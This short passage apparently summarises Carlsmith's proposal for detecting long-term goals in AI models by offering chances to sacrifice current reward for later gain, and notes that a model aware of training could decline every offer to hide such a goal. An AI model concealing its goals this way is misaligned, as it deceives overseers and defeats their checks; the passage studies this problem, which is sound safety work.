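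Carlsmith suggests that developers could look for long-term goals by offering a model chances to sacrifice reward in the current episode for something later, and then train it to decline. This should work best early in training, because a model that already understands how training works and wants to keep a long-term goal has a reason to decline every offer. It would then behave just like a model that cares only about the current episode.
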